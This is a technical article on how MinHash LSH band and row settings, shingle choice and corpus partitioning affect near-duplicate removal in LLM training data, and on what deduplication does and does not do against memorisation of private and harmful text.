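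The cut-off depends on how similar a corpus's copies are. The calculations show that several published settings miss more than half of pairs at a Jaccard similarity, s, of 0.8. At least one published setting, read literally, finds little besides exact copies.

### The nearest experiments

*MegaMath* (2025), which describes a mathematical corpus, considered thresholds of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 and chose 11 bands of ten rows. It mentions memorisation as a reason to deduplicate, but it attributes this choice to processor capacity and training experiments, and does not compare memorisation at the three thresholds.

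*Zyda* (2024), a report on a 1.3-trillion-token dataset, compares two settings on the same text. One used 32 bands of four rows to target a similarity of 0.4, and the other used nine bands of 13 rows to target 0.8. At 0.8, most of the duplicates looked very similar, while at 0.4 the developers also began to find the same content in different formats. The comparison measures how much text each setting removed but doesn't test how much a model would then copy.

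Research on memorisation tends to hold the threshold fixed. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, for example, removes near-duplicates at a similarity of 0.8 in its main experiments to study memorisation that duplication doesn't explain.

Lee and colleagues tried a second setting, 40 bands of 20 rows, but trained no model on the result. They plotted the similarities of the pairs that each setting matched. Both plots tailed off at the same point, which they took as a sign that they had found most of the near-duplicates in C4. This is reasonable evidence for pairs with a similarity above about 0.75. It is weak evidence for less similar pairs, because LSH has to match a pair before it can appear in the plot. At a similarity of 0.6, the first setting matches only 1.6% of pairs and the second only 0.15%.

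Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closest to a retraining test in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*. They removed near-duplicates above a similarity of 0.8 from a collection of news articles and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the rest. They then ran membership inference on articles that were not in the training data but were similar to articles that were. The expected false-positive rate was about 5%, but the test wrongly flagged 92% of the articles as training data when the similarity was between 0.5 and 0.7, and 99% when it was between 0.7 and 0.8.

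Articles that a 0.8 threshold leaves in place can therefore strongly affect what a model appears to have seen. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 might not help much on this test, since less similar articles had almost the same effect. But the test gives only yes-or-no verdicts, and with results so close to 100%, it cannot show whether one group leaves a stronger trace than the other. The experiment also measured detection after fine-tuning, not whether the model copied text.

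### The settings developers use

Published settings for web corpora vary widely. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) uses the same 450 bands of 20 rows as Lee and colleagues, which requires 9,000 MinHashes per document. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) uses 14 bands of eight rows, which requires 112.

Papers on more specialised corpora often use stricter settings. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues, 2025) used 20 bands of 13 rows for mathematical web pages, *UltraData-Code* (2026) used 17 bands of 15 for computer code, and *ManufactuBERT* (2025) used 20 bands of 20 for text about manufacturing. The tests in *RedPajama* (2024), a paper on a very large web dataset, used nine bands of 13, the same as Zyda's stricter setting.

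The table gives the match probability for each setting, recalculated from the formula 1 − (1 − s^r)^b. The threshold is (1/b)^(1/r). These figures do not account for a verification step.

| Source | Bands (b) | Rows (r) | Threshold | s = 0.7 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, used for training | 450 | 20 | 0.74 | 30% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| *The FineWeb Datasets* | 14 | 8 | 0.72 | 56% | 92% | over 99.9% |
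| *Olmo 3*, main setting | 26 | 11 | 0.74 | 41% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| *MegaMath* | 11 | 10 | 0.79 | 27% | 71% | 99.1% |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 20 | 13 | 0.79 | 18% | 68% | 99.7% |
| *UltraData-Code*, one shared band | 17 | 15 | 0.83 | 8% | 46% | 98% |
| *RedPajama* | 9 | 13 | 0.84 | 8% | 40% | 93% |
| Lee and colleagues, alternative | 40 | 20 | 0.83 | 3% | 37% | 99.4% |
| *ManufactuBERT* | 20 | 20 | 0.86 | 2% | 21% | 93% |

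With five-word shingles, two 500-word pages at s = 0.8 may differ in only about 11 scattered words, yet the last four settings in the table would miss most such pairs.

A stated similarity target of 0.8 is also a poor guide to what a tool will find. *Olmo 3*, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, and *Zyda* all describe their settings as targeting 0.8, but those settings match 90%, 68% and 40% of pairs at that similarity, respectively.

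Requiring more than one matching band makes a setting even stricter. *UltraData-Code* requires one, two or three, depending on the type of file. At s = 0.8, the match probability falls from 46% with one required band to 12% with two and 2% with three. At s = 0.9, it falls from 98% with one to 89% with two and 71% with three.

Some developers don't publish enough detail for this calculation. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a 501-billion-parameter model, describes each stage of its deduplication but doesn't give the numbers of bands and rows.

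### What happens when the letters are swapped

The meanings of b and r vary between papers. Lee and colleagues use b for the number of hashes in each band and r for the number of bands, so they write their setting as b = 20 and r = 450. Several later papers use the same notation, while others use b for the number of bands and r for the number of rows in each band.

A developer who entered Lee and colleagues' numbers into software that uses the other convention would get 20 bands of 450 rows. The threshold would be 0.993, and the tool would match only 20% of pairs at s = 0.99. At s = 0.98, the similarity of two 500-word pages that differ in one word, it would match about 0.2%. The tool would still remove identical documents, so the developer might see a lot of text disappear and assume it was working.

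Some papers may have swapped their numbers of bands and rows, either when running the tool or only when reporting the settings. *OpenCoder* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports 16 bands and 128 rows for a corpus of computer code. These settings would give a threshold of 0.98 and almost no chance of matching a pair with similarity s = 0.9. With 128 bands of 16 rows, which also uses 2,048 MinHashes, the threshold would be 0.74 and the tool would match 97% of pairs at s = 0.8. This step removed 6% of the files after exact matching, which is compatible with either configuration.

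*Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) contains a different inconsistency. It reports 40 bands of 20 rows, in Lee and colleagues' notation, and a 92.5% chance of matching a pair at s = 0.9. The formula gives 99.4% for that setting and 92.5% for 20 bands of 20 rows. Readers can notice such problems only when a paper reports a match probability as well as the number of bands and rows.

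### When the setting is too strict

Adding rows to each band without adding bands pushes the match probability towards zero for every pair that isn't identical. Eventually the method finds only the duplicates that exact matching would find, but uses more computation. Much of the benefit of finding near-duplicates disappears before that point.

Pages built from a template show how quickly the benefit can disappear. Suppose 1,000 pages share a template and every pair is equally similar. The upper limit worked out earlier for template pages gives the minimum number of pages that, on average, would match no other page and so stay in the corpus.

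| Setting | Pages left if s = 0.7 | Pages left if s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 450 bands of 20 rows | under 1 | under 1 |
| 14 bands of 8 rows | 36 | 1 |
| 20 bands of 13 rows | 190 | 8 |
| 40 bands of 20 rows | 440 | 19 |
| 9 bands of 13 rows | 470 | 110 |
| 20 bands of 20 rows | 660 | 140 |
| 16 bands of 128 rows | almost all | almost all |

For the larger model that Wei and colleagues trained, a passage was almost as easy to detect at 64 copies as at 256, but much harder at 16. If template wording behaves like their inserted passages, then at s = 0.7 the settings that leave 440 or more pages would give almost no protection against memorising this template, and those that leave about 40 would give some. This inference combines separate calculations and experiments, and the number of copies that matters will change with the size of the model and the corpus.

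Large groups partly offset a strict setting because each page has many possible matches, an advantage that a page with only one near-duplicate lacks. For clusters of 500 or more documents, *Olmo 3* switches to 200 bands of 31 rows, which match only 18% of pairs at s = 0.8. But if 500 pages from one template all have that similarity to one another, as few as three of them would match no other page.

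Results on C4 give a rough estimate of how much copying an over-strict setting would fail to prevent. C4's builders had already removed repeated paragraphs, so the model trained on ordinary C4 resembles one whose developer used only exact matching. The tenfold drop in copying after LSH, or sixfold after two passes, is therefore the benefit of finding near-duplicates, and an over-strict setting would lose roughly that much.

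This is also an inference, because nobody trained a model on C4 with an over-strict LSH setting. The earlier filter left one notice about desktop wallpaper in the corpus 40,340 times. If it also left some identical documents, even the strictest LSH setting would remove them, so part of the benefit would remain.

An over-strict setting removes less repetition than a better one would, but it can still remove a great deal from a corpus that has not been cleared of exact copies. Huang and colleagues found that nearly 75% of their code files were exact duplicates.

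### When the setting is too loose

Lee and colleagues' setting is among the least strict in the table, but it may still have been too strict to prevent some memorisation. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) measures how much better models predict a text when it was in their training data than when it was not. Deduplicating C4 with Lee and colleagues' LSH method hardly affected the texts for which this difference was largest. One explanation the paper offers is that the method was relatively conservative, since it removed only about 3% of the documents.

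Another explanation is unrelated to the setting. If a text has many copies, a model trained without one of them still learns it from the others, so the text gets a low score. The highest-scoring texts therefore probably have few copies, and deduplication would leave them alone at almost any threshold.

Whether a looser setting would catch more duplicates depends on how the pipeline treats matched pairs. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), on a corpus of Somali web pages, uses 16 bands of four rows, then computes the exact Jaccard similarity of each matched pair and rejects those below 0.8. By the formula, this setting matches 64% of pairs at s = 0.5, all of which the check rejects, and misses about one pair in 4,600 at s = 0.8. (The paper gives a match probability of 98.4% at s = 0.8, but the correct figure is 99.98%.) More bands would add pairs to check without removing noticeably more documents.

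Lee and colleagues write in their appendix that they checked a pair's edit similarity only if its Jaccard similarity was above 0.8. But several of the duplicates they print, such as advertisements for parking near two different restaurants, have an edit similarity of almost exactly 0.8. When two texts of equal length differ in a fifth of their words, their Jaccard similarity s is at most about 0.67, even if the differing words are all together at the end. Such pairs should have failed the Jaccard check, so the tool may not have applied it as the appendix describes.

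If the only check on matched pairs is edit similarity, extra bands can still help. At a Jaccard similarity of 0.67, 450 bands of 20 rows match 13% of pairs. Ten times as many bands would match 74%, and the edit-similarity check would accept many of the additional pairs. A Jaccard check at 0.8 would reject all of them.

Some tools have no verification step. *LSHBloom* (Khan, Underwood and colleagues, 2025) saves time and storage by treating every match as a duplicate. Reflection normally checks the edit distance of matched pairs, but it skips the full check for some highly repetitive clusters and very long documents, so it accepts some false matches.

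Without verification, a loose setting would match pages that have almost nothing in common. With 14 bands of one row each, two pages with s = 0.05 match about half the time. This would catch many pages that share only a single passage, which stricter settings miss. But it also matches 13% of pairs at s = 0.01, so in a corpus of a million pages, each page might match more than 100,000 others. Chains of matches would then join nearly all the pages into one cluster, and the tool would keep only one document from it.

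Less extreme settings can also destroy useful text. Suppose that any two pages on a large website have s = 0.3, so that more than half of each page's shingles appear nowhere else. With 32 bands of four rows and no verification, the tool could merge up to 77% of the pages. With 14 bands of eight rows, it could merge at most 3%.

The problem with loose band and row settings is lost original text rather than missed duplicates. If the developer makes up for the smaller corpus by training on it more times, some of the protection against copying may also be lost.

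### Choices that can matter more than bands and rows

Two developers can use the same bands and rows and delete very different documents. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) deduplicates a multilingual corpus with the same 14 bands of eight rows as FineWeb. FineWeb treats documents as duplicates if they match in at least one band, so it links 56% of pairs at s = 0.7. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* also requires more than 80% of the two documents' 112 MinHashes to agree, so only about 1% of pairs at s = 0.7 would pass.

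The two corpora also use different shingles, five words long in FineWeb and five characters long in the multilingual corpus, which changes the value of s. The table shows the effect for a 500-word page with 25 well-spaced words replaced, assuming that every word has five letters and no shingle occurs twice.

| Shingle | Example of a corpus that uses it | s | Match with 14 bands of 8 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
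| 5 characters | *Mix, MinHash, and Match* | 0.86 | 99% |
| 3 words | *SomaliWeb v1* | 0.74 | 73% |
| 24 characters | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | 0.62 | 26% |
| 5 words | *The FineWeb Datasets* | 0.60 | 20% |
| 13 words | *RedPajama* | 0.20 | 0.004% |

Changing the kind of shingle takes this pair of pages from almost certain to match to almost certain not to. Changing the bands and rows has a smaller effect. With five-word shingles, the pair would match 1.5% of the time under Lee and colleagues' 450 bands of 20 rows and 20% of the time under FineWeb's setting.

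The figures for five-character shingles are the least realistic, because the same short strings of letters recur often in ordinary text. This repetition also makes unrelated pages look more alike, so a developer who uses five-character shingles needs a stricter setting or a verification step.

Long shingles and a high threshold are especially strict together. The nine bands of 13 rows in *RedPajama* have a threshold of 0.84. With 13-word shingles, about three scattered changes to a 500-word page lower s to that threshold. With FineWeb's shingles and setting, it takes about 16 changes to reach that setting's threshold.

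Band and row settings have no effect on documents that the tool never compares. FineWeb consists of many snapshots of the web, and its developers deduplicated each one separately. *ManufactuBERT* notes that this leaves a substantial number of duplicates. If a page appears unchanged in 84 monthly snapshots, the number that RedPajama's second version draws on, separate deduplication would leave 84 identical copies, whatever the values of b and r. *FineWeb2* (2025), a later multilingual corpus, keeps FineWeb's bands, rows and shingles but compares all the documents in each language.

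Splitting a corpus to save computing power has a similar effect. *Olmo 3* removes exact copies across the whole collection, then divides the rest into 32 parts and runs LSH on each part separately. If documents are assigned at random, two near-duplicates have a one in 32 chance of landing in the same part, so LSH never compares about 97% of such pairs. Even if LSH worked perfectly within each part, it would leave about 13 documents from a group of 16 near-duplicates and 32 from a group of 1,000, so large groups shrink by a much greater proportion than small ones. A later step that removes repeated passages would reduce some of this repetition.

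There is a little direct evidence that incomplete comparison leads to copying. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports a memorisation test of a multilingual model on part of its training data. For one English and one French document from FineWeb, the model reproduced boilerplate such as page headers word for word. The developers attribute this to the lack of deduplication across FineWeb as a whole. That may be only partly right, because the model's text after the header was on a different topic from the original. If the header came from pages with different contents, comparing whole documents across all the snapshots might not have removed those pages.

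Developers also decide how many documents to keep from each group. Most keep one, but *UltraData-Code* keeps half. A group of 1,000 near-identical files would therefore leave 500 in the training data, even if the tool found every match.

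## Does deduplication protect private and harmful text?

Most developers keep one copy from each group of near-duplicates, so the text stays in the training data even if the tool finds every match. This hardly matters for a licence notice, but even one copy of a bank password is a risk. Lee and colleagues warn that deduplication is not enough to remove passwords or medical records, which they say should never be in training data. Their tenfold drop in copying is not a measure of privacy, because they counted a memorised phone number the same as a common phrase and left a systematic study of the risks to later work.

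LSH reduces repetition and doesn't remove content, so the protection it gives depends on how a private or harmful text repeats.

### A secret that occurs once

Deduplication at any sensible setting will keep a medical record that appears on only one page and has no near-duplicates. A model usually won't memorise the record from one copy, but models do memorise some passages that occur only once. Deduplication can slightly raise the risk if developers make up for the smaller corpus with extra passes over it, as Pythia's developers did.

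A lot of personal information may be this rare. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023) counted people's names in three datasets used for fine-tuning. In a set of European court cases, at least 90% of the names had fewer than three duplicates, but a few names recurred very often and raised the average to 4.66. In the Enron corpus, about half a million emails from a collapsed energy company, the average was 11.68. These figures are only a rough guide, because names aren't secret in themselves and the datasets are far smaller than a web corpus.

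General training corpora can also contain a lot of personal data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) matched the Enron emails against the Pile and found 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers in both. LSH would delete few of these if the messages containing them otherwise differ, even if the same address appears in hundreds of messages.

### Personal details on many pages

If pages on 100 websites contain little besides the same staff biography, LSH can delete 99 of the pages. But if 100 different pages of 300 words each end with the same 20-word contact line, LSH would keep them all, because they share so little text. A search for repeated 50-token strings would probably miss the line too, because it is too short.

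This may be one reason why Maricato found no benefit from deduplication in a test of real email addresses and phone numbers. The ordinary Pythia model reproduced the contact details in 86 of 500 documents and the deduplicated model in 90, before excluding answers that the models also gave to unrelated prompts. Deduplication also barely changed which details leaked, since 77 of these documents were the same for both models.

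Contact details leaked far more often from code than from prose. In a larger Pythia model, with 6.9 billion parameters and no deduplication, the rate was 35.8% for documents where code or markup came before the contact details and 12.1% for the rest. Programmers often put their name and address at the top of many different files, which LSH would treat as separate documents. This repetition could plausibly explain the gap, but Maricato did not count how often each address occurred.

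Some apparent leaks may be guesses from clues in the prompt. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested multilingual models on contact details from their training data in 32 languages. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. On average, the prompt gave away about 90% of each address the model completed, compared with 50% of each one it did not. A prompt might contain the person's name, or a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two. Among prompts that gave little away, the success rate was almost zero.

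Maricato's check excludes addresses that a model produces in any context, but not those it could guess from a name in the prompt, so some of the leaks in that test may be guesses. Deduplication would do little to prevent these.

### Biographies with a known number of copies

Wei and colleagues provide better evidence because they inserted biographies of invented people and chose the number of copies themselves. Each biography is a short, templated text with details such as a birthplace, university, date of birth, occupation, email address and long random ID. The researchers tested whether someone who knew part of a biography could use the model to infer a missing detail. In some tests the model ranked 10 or 15 possible answers, and in others it wrote the answer itself.

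When the tester had the fullest context, the eight-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens was close to 100% accurate for biographies with only 16 copies. Accuracy was much lower when the tester knew only the name. The researchers call their results lower bounds because better methods might recover more.

Success also varied by type of detail:

- **Email addresses** were easy to recover with every amount of context.
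- **Random IDs** were recoverable when the tester had the preceding biography, but the models could not write them from a name alone. Nobody can guess a random ID, so this is clear evidence of memorisation.
- **Occupations** were the hardest to infer. When the tester knew only the name and nationality, the models chose the right one less than half the time, even with many copies.
- **Nationalities** were partly guessable from names, even by models that had never trained on the biographies.

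In a membership inference test on the one-billion-parameter model, trained on 500 billion tokens, the AUC for biographies was 0.93 at 64 copies, 0.70 at 16, 0.56 at four and 0.51 at one. Cutting a biography from 64 copies to one would therefore take it from easy to detect to almost undetectable by this simple attack. This is the strongest evidence that deduplication can protect personal information, but it assumes that the tool finds every copy. The same test barely detected book passages with 16 copies, with an AUC of 0.55, so a few missed copies may matter more for personal records than for books.

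### When the wording changes but the facts do not

Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrased biographies, using GPT-4.1 mini to reword each copy while keeping every personal detail. With the fullest context, the larger model still chose the right detail 89% of the time, compared with 100% when trained on exact copies. When the tester knew only the name and the biography had many copies, the larger model was more accurate if trained on paraphrases than on exact copies. The smaller model could not write the details when trained on paraphrases, so the effect depends on model size and the form of the test.

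LSH would keep most of these paraphrases if they shared few shingles. Shilov and colleagues found that exact copying depends mainly on wording, but a date of birth is just as private in a reworded sentence. A fall in verbatim memorisation can therefore overstate the gain in privacy. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites similar evidence that how much text a model copies does not necessarily predict what someone can learn by questioning it.

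A model can even reveal traits that its training data never stated directly. Wei and colleagues inserted chats between people playing assigned characters, but left out the descriptions of those characters. At best, with 64 copies of each chat, the larger model matched a description to the right username out of ten 34% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

### Records that share a template

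Suppose a clinic accidentally publishes 1,000 letters of 200 words each, identical except for three well-spaced details of two words, such as a name or a diagnosis. With five-word shingles, two letters share 178 of their 214 distinct shingles, so s is 0.83. FineWeb's 14 bands of eight rows would match 97% of such pairs, and the tool would keep one patient's letter in full from the resulting cluster. It would remove nearly all the patients' details, but only because the letters are so similar, not because the details are private.

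If the form instead has ten blanks for such details, two completed forms share only 136 of 256 shingles, so s falls to 0.53 and the same setting matches only about 9% of pairs. By the ceiling worked out earlier for template pages, at least about 460 of the 1,000 forms would match no other and stay in the corpus.

The model would then train on the template hundreds of times and on each patient's details once. This repetition mainly reinforces the forms' shared wording, which is their least private part. But different people's records can also share fragments of personal details, such as surnames and email domains.

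*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tested the effect of such fragments in fine-tuning, using data with no exact duplicates of the email addresses it studied. Across repeated runs, the researchers identified 177 addresses that a model had memorised with the help of overlapping text. When they removed text containing names from these addresses and retrained the model from the relevant stage, it no longer memorised 167 of them. This filtering may also have removed the addresses themselves, so the result does not measure the effect of the fragments alone.

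The risk is different when many versions of a document concern the same person. *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026) gives the example of someone who uses a chatbot to update tax documents each month. The unchanged wording may then be the private part, and each altered version can help the model memorise it. LSH would help only if the versions were similar enough to match. Shilov and colleagues did not train models on chatbot conversations, so the example applies their findings to a new setting.

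### Harmful text that people repost

LSH deduplication should work well when many sites post the same harmful text with little else on the page. It will often miss quoted extracts, heavily edited versions and copies inside long discussions. It also keeps one copy of each text it finds, so it cannot remove a set of dangerous instructions from the corpus.

Some of the best evidence of widespread reposting is about state propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* describes Portal Kombat, a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe in several languages. Deduplication could reduce repetition within each language, but translations share almost no shingles, so at least one version per language would remain.

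A large amount of state media survives in deduplicated corpora. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from the FineWeb corpora, whose developers use LSH. State media made up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, another public corpus, closely matched state-coordinated articles. That is about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. Not all state media is harmful, and these figures show only what the corpora contain, not what models memorise.

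Such text can change a model's answers even when the model doesn't copy it. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues gave a small open model additional training on scripted Chinese news, according to UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say*. Its answers were more favourable than the unmodified model's nearly 80% of the time. The experiment did not test whether deduplication would weaken this effect.

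Audits of training data don't establish how often harmful text is repeated. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) examined ten corpora and found large amounts of duplicated text, personal information and toxic language. About half the documents in RedPajama were duplicates. But these separate findings don't show whether toxic documents have more copies than others.

No published study appears to have measured how much harmful text models reproduce before and after deduplication, so the claim that LSH protects against it is untested. Deduplication probably reduces word-for-word copying of posts whose near-duplicates it removes. But Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, point out that models can also memorise harmful ideas and toxic writing styles, which can appear in many different wordings.

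Lee and colleagues note that text giving attribution often recurs across documents, so a tool that removes repeated passages instead of whole documents might delete only the attribution and leave the content. In propaganda, the deleted line could name the government behind an article.

### What other measures add

Unlike deduplication, which always leaves one copy of a text, filtering can remove every copy. *Dolma* (2024), a report on an open corpus, describes classifiers that identify hateful and sexual content and a filter for personal information. Removing personal details or replacing them with special tokens made no difference to model performance, because these details were a tiny part of the data. Choosing a threshold for the toxic text filters was harder, because a strict one would have removed too much of the corpus.

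Filters also miss some private text. *GlotCC* (2024), which describes a corpus of minority languages, replaced email and internet addresses but left phone numbers in place because its search patterns flagged too many other numbers. Deduplication is still useful after filtering because a filter that misses a private page will normally miss every identical copy too, and deduplication can then reduce those copies to one.

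Recent work has begun to tailor these methods to particular risks. TildeOpen's developers added special filters for Russian-language text because Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state's, but they did not measure the filters' effect on memorisation. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) proposes masking repeated email addresses during fine-tuning, which reduces duplication without deleting whole examples.

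Another approach is to skip some tokens when calculating the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The model then has to guess those tokens to reproduce the passage. Suppose training skips one token in five and the model guesses each skipped token correctly half the time. Even if it gets all the others right, it completes a 50-token passage with probability 0.5¹⁰, about one in 1,000.

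Skipping tokens during training protects short secrets much less than long passages. If a phone number is four tokens long and training skips tokens at random, there is a 41% chance that it skips none of them. Training also has to skip the same tokens in every copy, or the model will see in one copy what was skipped in another. Using a hash of the preceding tokens to choose which ones to skip can keep the choice consistent across exact copies. In a fuzzy duplicate, however, a changed word can change the hash, so the model may train on a token that was skipped in another copy. These are calculations and inferences from how the method works, not measured results.

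Output filters check what a model writes before the user sees it. Maricato recommends comparing outputs with a list of known sensitive strings, because a leaked address appears exactly as it did in training. Changing the randomness of the model's answers made little difference to extraction. But the filter can only catch strings on the list, and a developer who has the list before training could delete them from the corpus instead.

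Even a good output filter leaves the memorised text inside the model. Hartmann and colleagues say that filtering may work when users can reach the model only through a company's service. Anyone who can download the model can run it without the filter. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* notes that people may still be able to recover information even when a system blocks exact copying.

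Maricato considers differential privacy the only defence with a guarantee. It adds noise during training to limit how much any one record can affect the model, which usually makes the model perform worse. In its simplest form, it ensures that adding or removing a record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. With ε = 1 and each document treated as a record, that factor is about 2.7 for a document that occurs once. If the document occurs ten times, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so removing duplicates makes the guarantee much stronger.

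## How can a chosen setting be tested?

The easiest way to test a setting is to check whether the tool finds the pairs of documents it should. Counting the repeated passages it leaves behind takes more work. Training a model on text with planted copies takes the most work, but it is the only one of these tests that measures memorisation directly.

### Does the tool find the right pairs?

The match formula predicts what share of pairs LSH will catch at each similarity. To check this, a developer needs pairs of known similarity that were chosen without using LSH. Random pairs are almost useless because so few are alike. If a million documents contain 10,000 near-duplicate pairs, only about one random pair in 50 million is a near-duplicate.

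In *FOLD*, Bore, Mishra and colleagues (2026) instead compared every pair among three million Common Crawl documents, which took five days. IBM's Data Prep Kit, a standard LSH tool, took two hours and found 92% of the near-duplicates with a similarity of at least 0.7, a share called recall. The all-pairs comparison was itself slightly inexact because it estimated similarity from MinHashes. With 112 MinHashes per document, the number the researchers normally use, a pair with a true similarity of 0.7 will often be estimated at 0.66 or 0.74.

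FOLD finds duplicates by searching a network of similar documents. At 30 million documents, its recall was 94% to 97%, measured against the near-duplicates that Data Prep Kit found rather than all near-duplicates. If Data Prep Kit again found 92% of all near-duplicates, FOLD's 97% recall on Common Crawl means it found at least about 89% of them.

A single recall figure can also hide a bad setting. Suppose 90% of a corpus's duplicates are identical and the rest have a similarity of 0.8. Nine bands of 13 rows would then find 94% of all duplicates but only 40% of the altered ones. Developers should therefore measure recall separately at each level of similarity.

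*PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) tested only whether its disk-based index made the same decisions as an ordinary LSH index with the same bands and rows, and found no false matches caused by the index. An index can pass this test with a poor setting. The test documents also reveal little about the setting, because pairs had a similarity of either 0.9 or zero, and even nine bands of 13 rows match 93% of pairs at 0.9.

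Their way of building test pairs is useful, though, and works at any similarity. Two documents with equally many shingles have similarity s if they have a fraction 2s/(1 + s) of them in common, which is 89% for s = 0.8 and 75% for s = 0.6. With 1,000 independent pairs at each level, the measured share of pairs flagged as candidates should usually fall within three percentage points of the share predicted from b and r. A much larger gap points to a mistake, such as swapped values of b and r.

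Khan and colleagues tested whether LSH finds copies of the same document, however similar the texts were. They made duplicates of scientific papers by extracting the text with different programs or truncating it at random. In sets of 50,000 documents, both ordinary LSH and their LSHBloom found 70% to 90% of the duplicates. In earlier tuning on 24,000 documents, a target similarity of 0.5 gave the best balance between missed duplicates and false matches. That target may not suit web pages, because half the duplicates were truncated papers and the best setting used single words as shingles.

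Khan and colleagues also describe a common way to choose b and r automatically. For a target similarity T, the software looks for values that keep two quantities small:

false matches = ∫ from 0 to T of 1 − (1 − t^r)^b dt

missed pairs = ∫ from T to 1 of (1 − t^r)^b dt

With T = 0.8 and 128 MinHashes, this method produces nine bands. *RedPajama* and the stricter setting in *Zyda* also use nine bands, so the method may explain why they match only 40% of pairs at their stated target. The integrals give every similarity equal weight, as if pairs at 0.1 were no more common than pairs at 0.9. A developer who has measured the similarities in a corpus could weight them by how often they occur.

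### How much repetition is left?

A tool can find nearly all near-duplicate documents and still leave the same licence notice on thousands of pages. To find such passages, a developer can draw random 50-token or 100-token passages from the deduplicated corpus and count their exact and altered copies. Shilov and colleagues did this kind of search on SlimPajama. Nobody appears to have published such counts for the same corpus deduplicated at several band and row settings.

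Random sampling finds heavily repeated text quickly, because a passage with 1,000 copies is 1,000 times as likely to come up as a passage with one. For the same reason, it exaggerates how many different passages are repeated. Dividing each result by its number of copies corrects this.

A test can use a small sample of documents, but it has to search the whole corpus for their duplicates. Yang and colleagues deduplicated about 2.5 billion documents in 100 batches. Only about 2% of the documents in a batch duplicated others in that batch, but by the last batches the tool was removing about 40% of documents, mostly because they matched something in an earlier batch. A developer who checked only one batch would have missed most of the repetition.

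The length of the matched run also matters. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, the link between memorisation and shared eight-token runs did not hold for one model on the Enron emails. The passages it had not memorised shared more of these runs with other emails than the memorised passages did, probably because so many emails contain the same headers and disclaimers. With 32-token runs, the memorised passages had more overlap.

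### How well do the counts predict memorisation?

The same paper gives some evidence on whether counting copies can replace training. Its researchers fine-tuned three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on a million 128-token sequences from each of six sources. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model reproduced its second 50 tokens exactly when given the first 50, and had not done so before fine-tuning.

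One study used MinHash and LSH to find near-duplicates, with five-token shingles and an estimated similarity of at least 0.8. A classifier then predicted which sequences a model would memorise from the number of exact and near copies and from how well the text compressed. Its AUC for telling memorised sequences from the rest ranged from about 0.66 on FineWeb to 0.96 on chatbot conversations. In the tests without duplicates, compressibility alone never gave an AUC above 0.78, so the copy counts probably accounted for much of the classifier's success on conversations.

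The researchers also removed duplicates from the classifier's data and added measurements from the original model, such as how well it predicted a sequence and how much one training step improved the prediction. The AUC was then between 0.85 and 0.999. But the language models had trained on the duplicates, so this result does not show that the memorisation would have remained after deduplication.

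The duplicate check also missed some repetition. At least four of the memorised FineWeb sequences printed in the paper come from the same cookie notice, but they start at different points and include different amounts of other text. By calculation, two 128-token windows on the same text have a similarity below 0.8 if one starts only 14 tokens after the other. Some of the memorisation that seemed unrelated to duplication may therefore have come from copies like these.

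A test of deduplication needs a comparison with deleting the same amount of data at random. In the paper's experiment, the researchers removed the 10% of code sequences that a classifier ranked as most likely to be memorised, then fine-tuned the model again. Over three runs, the memorised share fell from 3.71% to 1.86%. Removing a random 10% only lowered it to 3.65%, so the smaller amount of data was not the main cause of the drop.

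### Planting passages before deduplication

Wei and colleagues chose how many copies of each text their models trained on, but a developer testing a deduplication setting has to plant the copies before running the tool and count how many it removes. Each planted page would combine a newly written passage that occurs nowhere else with text that varies from page to page. The amount of varying text determines how similar the pages are. Some pages should share only the passage, to measure what document matching misses. Others should contain altered versions of the passage, so that the developer can compare their effect with ρ.

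The developer should also write similar passages and leave them out of training as controls. Cooper and colleagues score each passage by the probability the model gives its ending, and count a training passage as memorised only if it scores higher than nearly all the controls. With N controls, the lowest false-positive rate this method can guarantee is 1/(N + 1), which is about 1% for 100 controls and 0.02% for 5,000.

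Subtracting the false-positive rate from the share of training passages above the cut-off gives an estimate of the share the model memorised. On Wikipedia, with a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, the estimate was 2.64% for 50-token endings and 1.06% for 10-token endings, which are easier to guess.

### Errors that flatter a setting

A developer who compares a model's output only with the deduplicated corpus can underestimate copying. Suppose a tool keeps three of 100 slightly different versions of a notice, and the model learns enough from those three to write out a deleted version. A search of the remaining text may find no 50-token match. The more text a setting deletes, the less there is to match, so measured copying could fall even if the output stayed the same. The developer should compare every model's output with the original corpus and give every model the same prompts.

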